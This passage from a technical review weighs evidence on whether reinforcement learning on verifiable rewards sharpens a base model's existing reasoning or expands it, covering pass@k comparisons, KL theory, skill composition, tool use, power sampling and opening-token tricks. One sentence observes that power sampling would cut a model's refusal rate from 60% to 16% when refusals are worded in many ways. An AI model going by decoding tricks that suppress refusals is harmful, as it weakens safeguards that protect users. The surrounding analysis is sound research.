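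This is good evidence that the base model can solve most of what the trained model solves. Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's output distribution. That claim relies on the perplexity comparison for two problems, which is too weak to support it.

### Distillation as a contrast

Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. Because the same network learned to solve more problems from a stronger model's solutions, neither the network's size nor the benchmark was what limited how many problems the base model could solve.

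The distilled model and the RLVR model in that comparison had different training data. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions maintained or raised pass@256 on all six math benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but with 256 attempts the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 55.2%. The two methods still received different amounts of information, because a written solution shows how to solve a problem and a reward only shows whether an attempt succeeded.

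### Later tests of the same claim

Wu and colleagues also tested released models with many more samples, up to 8,192 per math problem. Their main example is ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers trained for unusually long with methods meant to encourage exploration. Of 3,404 questions in mathematics and other subjects, the second version of ProRL and its starting model both solved the same 2,388. ProRL alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175.

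If gains and losses were equally likely, chance would almost never produce such a lopsided split. Losses also exceeded gains in the other seven comparisons, but some of those differences were small. Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost 23 questions and gained 16, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Most of the starting models had already received some post-training, as in Yue and colleagues' programming tests. ProRL started from a distilled model.

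Results for single tasks show two different ways a starting model can catch up. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL's first version solved 96% of problems on the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Training had made success far more reliable without reducing coverage. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the starting model rose from 4% with one attempt to 40% with 1,024, while ProRL rose only from 28% to 30%.

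Losses can also build up during training. When Wu and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, its pass@256 on an olympiad benchmark fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a similar trend: training makes some new problems solvable within 256 samples, but losses on previously solvable problems increasingly offset these gains.

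Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 when they sampled it 64 times on each.

This test was easy to pass. Du and colleagues chose problems that the base model got wrong with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. With sampling, the base model was right 23.5% of the time on average, and a problem with that success rate has less than a one in ten million chance of going unsolved in 64 samples. The result shows that a wrong greedy answer is poor evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A harder test would start with problems that the base model fails to solve in hundreds of samples and check whether the trained model solves them.

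Other recent results vary. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 for some model-benchmark pairs and lowered it for others, with an average slightly below the base model's. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

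### What training amplifies when the pretraining data is known

Many of these experiments use base models whose developers have not fully disclosed the pretraining data, so researchers cannot trace what reinforcement learning is amplifying. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on open mathematical text and up to three sets of worked solutions. Two of the sets solve problems with code, each in its own format, and the third uses ordinary language, so researchers can tell from an answer's format which set it resembles.

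Reinforcement learning on GSM8K quickly made one format dominant. In one 150-million-parameter model, almost all answers took the format of TinyGSM, one of the two code sets, before the first pass through the problems ended. Accuracy rose fastest over the same period. Pass@64 fell slightly toward the end of training, as expected if reinforcement learning sharpens the model's output distribution.

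The format that dominated after training was not always the one that was initially most common or most accurate. One model initially gave 62% of its answers in the other code format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's format dominated after training. Zhao and colleagues then pretrained a new model on twice as much of the other code set. It started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but this time the other format dominated after training and final accuracy was lower. Model size also mattered, as a 1-billion-parameter model ended up answering mainly in ordinary language, its rarest format at the start.

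*Echo Chamber* provides unusually direct evidence of amplification, but mostly of answer formats, which are easier to track than ways of reasoning. The design also makes amplification likely, because all three solution sets were built partly from the GSM8K training problems that the models later saw in reinforcement learning. The results on recent AIME problems, which are much harder than GSM8K, go against a simple sharpening account, because pass@64 improved after training even though pass@1 hardly changed.

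### Why theory predicts sharpening but not crossing

The KL-penalized training objective should produce sharpening. Its best solution, q*, is the base distribution p₀ multiplied by exp(R/β) and divided by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Here R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

For any distribution q, substituting q* into the objective gives

average reward − β · KL(q ‖ p₀) = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ q*)

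The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when q equals q*. Ideal training therefore ends at q*. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero however high its reward. Under Li and Liu's formula for the odds between two responses, a response that starts out a million times rarer than another overtakes it only if its reward is higher by more than 13.8β.

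Reweighting explains why pass@1 rises but not why the curves cross. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so it never lowers the success rate on any problem.

Wu and colleagues point out that an ideally trained model would match or beat its base model's pass@k at every k. If a real trained model falls behind by more than sampling error, its training must have departed from the ideal.

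Many RLVR recipes, including DAPO and Oat-Zero, drop the KL penalty, and Yue and colleagues did the same in their own training runs. Without the penalty, all distributions that always give correct answers score equally well, even one that repeats a single solution to each problem, so the objective does nothing to preserve variety. The objective also no longer ties the model to the base distribution, which now influences training through the starting point and the responses the model happens to sample.

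Results differ on how much the penalty helps. Zhao and colleagues found that raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 kept pass@64 stable, with about the same final pass@1. Yue and colleagues found that adding the penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 gave a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than using no penalty. A coefficient of 0.001 may be too weak to protect rare solutions, but that would not explain why adding the penalty lowered pass@128.

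Training also departs from the ideal because it uses only a few samples per problem, and Zhou uses this to explain which problems a model loses the ability to solve. GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. In a group of eight with one correct response, the correct one gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training favors the correct solution. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides almost no signal.

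If the base model rarely solves a problem, most groups of samples drawn for that problem during training contain no correct solution. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the parameters that all problems share and makes the model's outputs less varied. A rare correct solution may therefore become even rarer before training can reward it. If this explanation is right, the problems that the trained model stops solving should mainly be ones that the base model solves rarely, but often enough for a correct solution to appear in 256 samples.

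Zhou tested the idea by replacing the usual training update with a penalty for moving away from the base model on problems where all eight base-model samples failed. This method reached a pass@256 of 73.0% on Omni-MATH, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

The mechanism is plausible, but Zhou's numbers support it only weakly. The paper reports that ordinary training lost an average of 654 of these rarely solved problems but only 201 problems of all kinds in the same diagnostic study, which is impossible because the second figure should include the first. The benchmark scores of the base model and one GRPO run also match Yue and colleagues' published pass@1 and pass@256 figures to the decimal, although the training settings differed, so these scores may not be an independent replication.

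### What a crossing curve implies

Besides the crossing curves, the way RLVR trains also supports the case for sharpening. RLVR learns from responses the model produces, and there are so many possible texts that pretraining largely determines which ones it will try. Yue and colleagues argue that responses far from the base model's habits are usually invalid or nonsensical and earn no reward, so training leads back to what the model already does. Changing the algorithm made little difference. Across six algorithms, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, far below the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%. Drawing 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Together with the distillation result, these findings suggest that the main constraint is where the training solutions come from. Yue and colleagues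 limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods and expect that better exploration, or training in which a model acts repeatedly and receives feedback, could go further.

A crossing supports part of this argument. If training had raised or preserved the success rate on every problem, pass@k could not have fallen at any k. So a crossing too large to be sampling error means that training lowered the success rate on at least some problems.

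A trained model can learn to solve new problems even if the base model overtakes it at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of three problems in 5% of samples and never solves a fourth. After training, the model always solves the first and fourth problems and never solves the other two. Training raises pass@1 from 3.75% to 50%, but the base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's at k = 22 and approaches 75% as k grows. Lists of the problems each model solved, like those for AIME24, are therefore more informative than the curves.

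A trained model may also still be able to solve the problems it seems to have lost. If its success rate on a problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, it will often fail to solve that problem in 256 samples, but might solve it with more. Conversely, curves that meet without crossing may only show that both models have solved every problem in the benchmark, as in the graph-coloring task.

When a base model overtakes a trained model at high sample counts, the result is specific to the training recipe and starting model tested. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32 when the model had already been trained on written solutions to the same questions, but raised it when it started directly from the pretraining checkpoint.

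## When does training produce answers that base-model sampling does not find?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model fails in every sample. Since there are no correct solutions to those problems to reward, the improvement has to come from learning on other prompts, from combining skills the model already has, or from information the model gets through tools. The evidence is strongest for combining skills.

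### What a model can learn from problems it never solves

In GRPO, a group of samples that all fail produces almost no update. Some other algorithms give each failure a negative reward without subtracting the group's average. Training then lowers the probability of the failed responses, which raises the probability of all other responses, though correct solutions may be a tiny share of those.

A large set of hard problems can provide rewards even when the model rarely solves any one of them. Suppose a model solves each of 7,500 training problems once in 1,000 samples on average. Eight samples of one problem include a success less than 1% of the time, but eight samples of every problem yield about 60 successes in total. If those successes share a method, rewarding them can help the model with problems it has never solved.

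This probably explains the Gemma result in Qu's experiment, where the model had solved six of the 2,000 training prompts, with 64 samples each, but none of the held-out problems. If each of the six was solved only once, the success rate was about 1 in 21,000 samples. At that rate, the 9,600 samples in the held-out test would include no successes about 64% of the time.

What a model learns on some problems does not always help with others. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on physics, repeatedly returning to the same 60 hard problems. The model's success rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on the held-out set. The run was short, with at most 60 updates, so longer training might have had a wider effect.

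### Longer training and earlier training

The best-known claim of expansion is in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. The technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how to keep such long runs stable. One technique is to periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the current model, which lets training move further from the starting point. In the ideal case, each round between resets multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, so m rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty m times weaker.

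The report's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which started from a distilled model, gained 14.7% in mathematics, 25.1% in science and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains could reflect either sharpening or expansion. In Wu and colleagues' large-budget test, which can distinguish the two, ProRL's second version lost more solvable questions than it gained. Prolonged training may therefore have produced some new solutions, but it did not increase the total number of questions the model could solve.

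*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tests the opposite change, starting reinforcement learning much earlier. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints saved along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32. The paper attributes sharpening to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first, because a model that has already seen written solutions has less to discover.

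The data do not fully support that conclusion. The tests stop at 32 samples, while many of the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments needed more than that to overtake their trained versions. The prompts for the base checkpoints also included eight worked examples, whereas those for the trained models included none, and training had rewarded correct formatting. Some runs on the earliest checkpoints did not improve, and the reported gains exclude those runs.

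The results on harder problems suggest that pretraining still determines much of what reinforcement learning can achieve. On the MATH benchmark, reinforcement learning from the checkpoints was less effective. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining made the gains much larger, but quadrupling the model's size did not.

### Gains hidden by losses

A falling pass@256 can hide newly solved problems if the model loses more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* explains why standard training should produce such losses. For a problem with per-sample rate p, the benefit to pass@k of a small increase in p is

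d(pass@k)/dp = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 256, this is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Further training on a problem that the model already solves in one of eight training samples therefore barely raises pass@256, but it can still make the model lose rare solutions to other problems.

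One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The base model had failed 265 held-out problems in all 256 samples. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once, but by the end it solved only 38. It also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Many of the 70 gains could be luck. In 43 of them, the trained model produced only one correct response. If training had not changed the success rate, that one success would have been just as likely to appear in the base model's 256 samples as in the trained model's. Only three problems went from zero successes to five or more. With an unchanged success rate, five successes would all fall in the trained model's samples about 3% of the time, so a few such cases among 976 problems are weak evidence of new ability. The losses are more convincing,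 because the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

Another experiment updated the model only on problems where all eight training samples had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on both benchmarks tested. The updates could only lower the probability of wrong answers, so the gain is evidence that learning from failures can help. But the base model may already have been able to solve those problems, since eight samples often miss a solution that 256 would find. The result is better evidence that RLVR need not reduce coverage than that it creates new abilities.

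A less restrictive method concentrated training on problems the model rarely solved. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's.

### Unfinished answers

Token limits can make a starting model look less able than it is, and can also make a trained model appear to have learned something new. Suppose the starting model finishes half of its solutions within the limit and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. If training raises the finishing rate to 90% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 72%.

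Yang's comparison of 20 released models separates this effect from the others. It divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the effect of completing more answers within the limit, and reliability is the effect of being right more often among completed answers. Reach is the luck-corrected score described earlier and is meant to capture new knowledge. A success counts as new only if the starting model finished all eight samples and got every one wrong.

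At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the combined size of the finishing and reliability effects. Sixteen of the models were trained under limits that let their starting models finish at least 93% of their physics solutions, and reliability rose in all sixteen at those limits. Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets.

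Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of them, Yang drew 56 more samples from the starting model, which solved 87. Another 22 cases disappeared when both models generated new samples, nine depended on the form of the answer, and three survived. Yang read the other 23 cases without resampling, and two survived. ProRL's second version accounts for two of the five surviving cases. It was trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and in Yang's main calculation, its whole gain on physics at that limit came from finishing its answers.

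The definition of reach may be too strict. A success by the trained model does not count as new if the starting model left even one of its eight samples unfinished and got the others wrong. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain where the starting model usually had enough tokens to finish, and about a third elsewhere. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the ones the trained models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved by the starting model would put ProRL's reach at 6.7 points. Distillation had already broadened what the starting models could solve, so the low figures may not apply to reinforcement learning on a base model.

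### Combining known skills

Training can make long solutions much more likely by improving the steps that connect their parts. Suppose a model can do every part of a five-part problem but correctly hands each result to the next part only 5% of the time. With four handoffs, it solves the whole problem about once in 160,000 samples. But it solves two-part problems, which have one handoff, 5% of the time, and training can reward those successes. If the handoff rate rises to 90% and the improvement carries over to longer chains, the model solves the five-part problem 66% of the time, even though training never rewarded a five-part solution. Training has made each handoff more reliable and so expanded the set of problems the model solves within an ordinary sample budget.

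Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this kind of learning with functions that transform strings. They trained a model on individual functions but withheld compositions such as f(g(x)). The model then learned unseen compositions through reinforcement learning and could use the skill in new settings. The datasets on Hugging Face include training problems at levels 1 and 2 and test problems at level 8, where the level appears to be the number of functions composed.

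*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* compares such gains directly with repeated sampling. Its authors pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew the full pretraining distribution and could check every step. They then trained it with RL, rewarding only correct final answers. The RL-trained model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more samples. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful samples helped at first, but the gains leveled off.

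Some kinds of composition are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and found that training carried over to longer problems and to tree shapes the model had not seen. Models learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle when most of the operations were on the right-hand side, as in 8 − (6 / (1 + 2)). One possible reason is that the model has to write the 8 before it has worked out the rest.

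Training on separate skills may not be enough for a model to solve problems that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often reached more than 69% accuracy on the individual math skills they practiced, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. Reinforcement learning gave no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. When a problem required a new kind of strategy, accuracy usually stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not teach a model to combine them.

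Training on short chains of problems can improve accuracy on longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of math problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These results show that the skill carries over to longer chains, but they don't show that sampling would have missed the solutions, since a model that solves every problem 40% of the time would solve about 98% of them within eight attempts.

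*Select and Improve* (2026) found a case where reinforcement learning could improve composition only after the model had trained on examples of it. The task was to solve a chain of small algebra problems, passing each result to the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if supervised fine-tuning had included two-problem chains. Without those shorter chains, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

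### Using tools

A model with a search tool can find answers that it would be unlikely to find without the tool, no matter how many times it was sampled. For example, a model asked "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. Each search result becomes part of the prompt for the next step, which changes the distribution the model samples from.

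Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured this with PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with at most T rounds of tool use per attempt. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already received post-training. Using 200 questions, they trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another on written demonstrations. They then drew 64 samples per question from each model.

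Access to a search tool made far more difference than training did on 100 questions that required two dependent searches. The starting model solved 3% without searching, 67% with one search round and 77% with up to five. With up to five rounds, the copy trained with reinforcement learning solved 81% and the copy trained on demonstrations solved 73%.

Zhai and colleagues interpret the increase from 77 to 81 solved questions as an expansion of what the model can do. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On the control, math problems without tools, the trained model gained three and lost three. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved only 78 of the search questions. The evidence that reinforcement learning preserves more than training on demonstrations is stronger,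 since the reinforcement-learning model solved nine questions that the demonstration-trained model missed, while the reverse happened only once.

On the five gained questions, the starting model found the right first paragraph but failed to turn it into a useful second search. The trained model made a similar first search and then copied the needed name directly. Zhai and colleagues describe this change as a reweighting of strategies that the starting model already had. This agrees with the other evidence on composition, where connecting known steps better makes a complete solution more likely.

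### Primitives and paths

Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on two properties of the model before training. Full-solution support is the extent to which the model already produces complete solutions, measured by pass@k at the largest practical budget. Primitive coverage is the extent to which it can perform the component skills (primitives) when given the correct intermediate result and told the next operation. Qu scores a problem's primitive coverage by its weakest component, because one unreliable step can block the whole solution.

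If the base model scores high on both component skills and complete solutions, Qu predicts amplification, with large gains at small k and little change at large k. If the model has the skills but rarely produces complete solutions, the problem is composition-limited. Reinforcement learning may then expand what the model can solve, if some training samples succeed and can be rewarded. If the model lacks the skills and rarely produces complete solutions, the problem is acquisition-limited and probably requires other training first. If the model produces complete solutions but seems to lack the component skills, the test may be faulty or the model may be solving the problem in an unexpected way.

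In Qu's experiment, one operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine. Each test problem chained two to four operations and used both kinds. Qu varied the initial supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model. The table shows pass@64 before and after reinforcement learning.

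| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 300 mixed chains | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 mixed chains | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Both, then 300 mixed chains | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

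The two Qwen models had mastered both operations but learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they had seen some examples of chaining them. After 100 examples, they produced a few correct chains for reinforcement learning to reward, and it then raised pass@64 substantially.

The evidence for primitive coverage as a separate predictor is weaker. Models trained on rotation and then on 300 mixed chains scored about zero when Qu tested the addition operation alone, yet they used it correctly within some chains and improved with reinforcement learning. Testing a skill in isolation can miss it if the model has only learned to use it in context. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that primitive coverage improves predictions beyond full-solution support. The models and tasks were also small, and most real problems have no single correct division into component skills.

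### Where the two camps disagree

Much of the conflict comes from studying different starting points. Yue and colleagues mostly tested math problems that base models could solve within hundreds of samples, so there were few problems where training could show expansion. Yuan and colleagues created a task in which the model had learned the parts but not how to combine them. In Qu's terms, the first setting shows amplification and the second is composition-limited, so both results can be correct.

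*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* attributes sharpening to earlier supervised fine-tuning. But most of the trained math models in Yue and colleagues' experiments had gone directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their base models still overtook them with enough samples. The papers' different sample budgets may explain the conflict. Drawing several hundred samples from the early checkpoints in *RL Excursions* and from their trained versions would show whether the checkpoints also overtake the trained versions.

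Yuan and colleagues also disagree with *Select and Improve* about whether a model needs examples of composition before reinforcement learning. Different success rates at the start of training could explain this, because *Select and Improve* used chains of three to five parts, which a model is less likely to complete by chance than a composition of two functions. Researchers could check this by measuring how often each model solved its training problems before the first update.

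Part of the dispute is over what counts as new. Zhai and colleagues describe the same change as both expansion and reweighting, which are compatible if expansion means success within a stated budget. Yang's stricter definition also excludes gains from finishing more answers. The overtraining study and Yue and colleagues agree that standard training often lowers pass@256. Yue and colleagues treat the decline as evidence that the base model sets the limit, while the overtraining study attributes it to continued updates on problems the model can already solve. Its experiment with failed problems supports the view that training can avoid the decline, but there were too few clearly new solutions to show how far training can go beyond the base model.

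## How much of a trained model's gain can be recovered without training?

If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model's output distribution, sharpening that distribution directly should give similar scores without training. Recent experiments have tried this by changing the sampling method or by supplying a few tokens of the base model's response.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each whole response to a power α:

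q(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z(x)

Here p is the base distribution, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one. With α = 4, the value used for reasoning tasks, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Ideal KL-penalized training would produce the same distribution if the reward were the response's log-probability under the base model and the penalty strength β were 1/(α − 1). The method needs no answer key, but it relies on probable responses being correct more often than improbable ones.

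Sampling at temperature 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a model has four possible responses. One begins with token A and has a probability of 40%, and the other three begin with token B and have a probability of 20% each. Ordinary sampling starts with A 40% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1/4 gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so it starts with A only 16% of the time. Power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴, so it starts with A 84% of the time.

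Karan and Du argue that this difference helps with reasoning, because power sampling avoids tokens that are likely but lead only to unlikely continuations. For the same reason, power sampling puts any behavior that can be worded in many ways at a disadvantage. If the response starting with A complied with a request and the three starting with B were differently worded refusals, power sampling would cut the refusal rate from 60% to 16%.

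Sampling from q directly is impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. The program starts with a draft y, picks a random position in it, and has the base model rewrite everything from there on. It accepts the rewrite y′ with probability

min(1, [p(y′)^α · g(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α · g(y′ | y)])

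and otherwise keeps the old draft. Here g(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current draft is y, and the two g terms correct for the fact that the program proposes some rewrites more often than others. With enough repetitions the drafts become samples from q, but long texts may need an enormous number. As a compromise, Karan and Du build the response in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten rewrites after adding each block. On MATH500, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

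Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of MATH500 problems with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after training with GRPO. Power sampling therefore recovered 87% of the gain from training. But lowering the sampling temperature alone raised accuracy to 69.0%, recovering 67% of the gain. Power sampling also had higher coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one of k samples) than the GRPO model at every k above 1, and it matched the base model at large k.

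Karan and Du also report that power sampling can beat GRPO on programming problems, although the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. The largest margin came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which had already received some post-training and scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO. Its score before GRPO was 21.3%, so part of the margin comes from GRPO making the model worse. In a talk on the work, they note that sharpening may explain more of the effects of reinforcement learning in some settings than in others.

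### Power sampling on harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling at temperature 0.6. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding, which takes far less computation than power sampling.

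Power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. A language model usually gives a high probability to repeating a phrase that it has already repeated several times, so a method that favors probable text may also favor loops.

Even on MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain from training for this model, compared with 87% in Karan and Du's experiment. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because sampling at temperature 0.6 already sharpens the distribution somewhat. But if we measure Karan and Du's gains from their low-temperature score, power sampling still recovers 61%.

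The training runs also differed in their effect on response length. Karan and Du's GRPO model produced MATH500 solutions about as long as the base model's (671 tokens against 600), whereas training doubled the length of the Qwen3 model's AIME responses, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500. Sharpening the base model's usual responses may not be enough to produce that longer style. Ten rewrites per block may also be too few for the sampler to get close to q when responses can run to 8,192 tokens. The AIME result is therefore evidence against the practical method, and weaker evidence against the distribution it approximates.

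### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

The same study then took a small share of the tokens from the trained model. At every step, both models computed next-token probabilities from the same preceding text. If their most likely tokens differed, the program used the trained model's. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 rose to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain (95% interval, 77% to 109%).

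Replacing four percent of the tokens still gives the base model a lot of help. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 in each, and every choice could depend on the problem and the solution so far. In 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements swapped ordinary content words, and fewer than 3% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

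Every response from this hybrid began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to begin with that word alone raised pass@1 to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. This figure is rough because the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. When the researchers kept the opening and used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, pass@1 was 14.7%. Most of the later benefit therefore came from the trained model's particular choices, and only a little came from avoiding unlikely tokens.

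Simple rules for inserting reflective words did not work. A rule that forced "Wait" when the base model started a new section after a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. The trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per response on average, but did so where it suited the solution. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that training mainly teaches timing.

With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, and the hybrid still runs the trained model at every step. The experiment helps locate the gain from training, but it does not show that most of that gain could be recovered without training.

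### Two opening tokens

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) got large gains from two fixed tokens that they chose without using a trained model. Their main example is Olmo-3-7B, a base model whose training data is public. The prompt's last sentence had no period, so the model usually began its response by adding one. If it then started a new line, it often gave a bare answer or restated the problem, but if it left a blank line, it nearly always wrote "Okay" and reasoned at length.

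Wang and colleagues started the base model's responses with two tokens, one for a period and blank line and another for "Okay". This raised its pass@1 on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. To find this opening, they listed 20 that the base model was likely to write, sampled 16 responses after each one on 30 training problems, and picked the opening whose final answers agreed most often, which required no answer key. Ten random openings scored between 27% and 47%, so merely disturbing the start of the response does not explain the improvement.

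The opening raised coverage (pass@16) only from 94.0% to 95.4%, so it mostly made success more frequent on problems the base model could already solve. Reinforcement learning seems to have done much the same, raising the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued openings written by the trained model, while the trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, barely above the base model's own 41.7%. For this model and benchmark, these results are strong evidence that training mainly changed how responses begin.

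The opening recovered less of the gain on harder problems. On AIME 2024, it raised Olmo's pass@1 from 12% to 23%, while the trained version scored 35%. Yet the opening "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score on the same problems from 10% to 30%, above the 27% it reached after reinforcement learning. That training run lasted only 300 steps and used problems from the easier MATH benchmark, so it may have added little beyond a better opening. How much of the gain an opening recovers therefore depends on the training run as well as the base model.

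Short openings also raised the MATH500 scores of Olmo-3-32B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B by 15 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. But none of the openings tested on Llama-3.1-8B raised its score above 2% with the prompt used for Olmo-3-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most 3 percentage points from any opening tested, and the opening "Okay" slightly lowered its score. Wang and colleagues think an opening works because of what followed it in the training data, which would explain why the same word helps one model and not another.

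### Changing what an opening means

Wang and colleagues could test this explanation because Olmo's training data is public. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the model's mid-training data, a selected mixture used late in pretraining. They took a 10-billion-token version of the mixture and replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In another version, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. They then repeated mid-training on each version from the same checkpoint, with the documents in the same order. The table shows pass@1 on MATH500.

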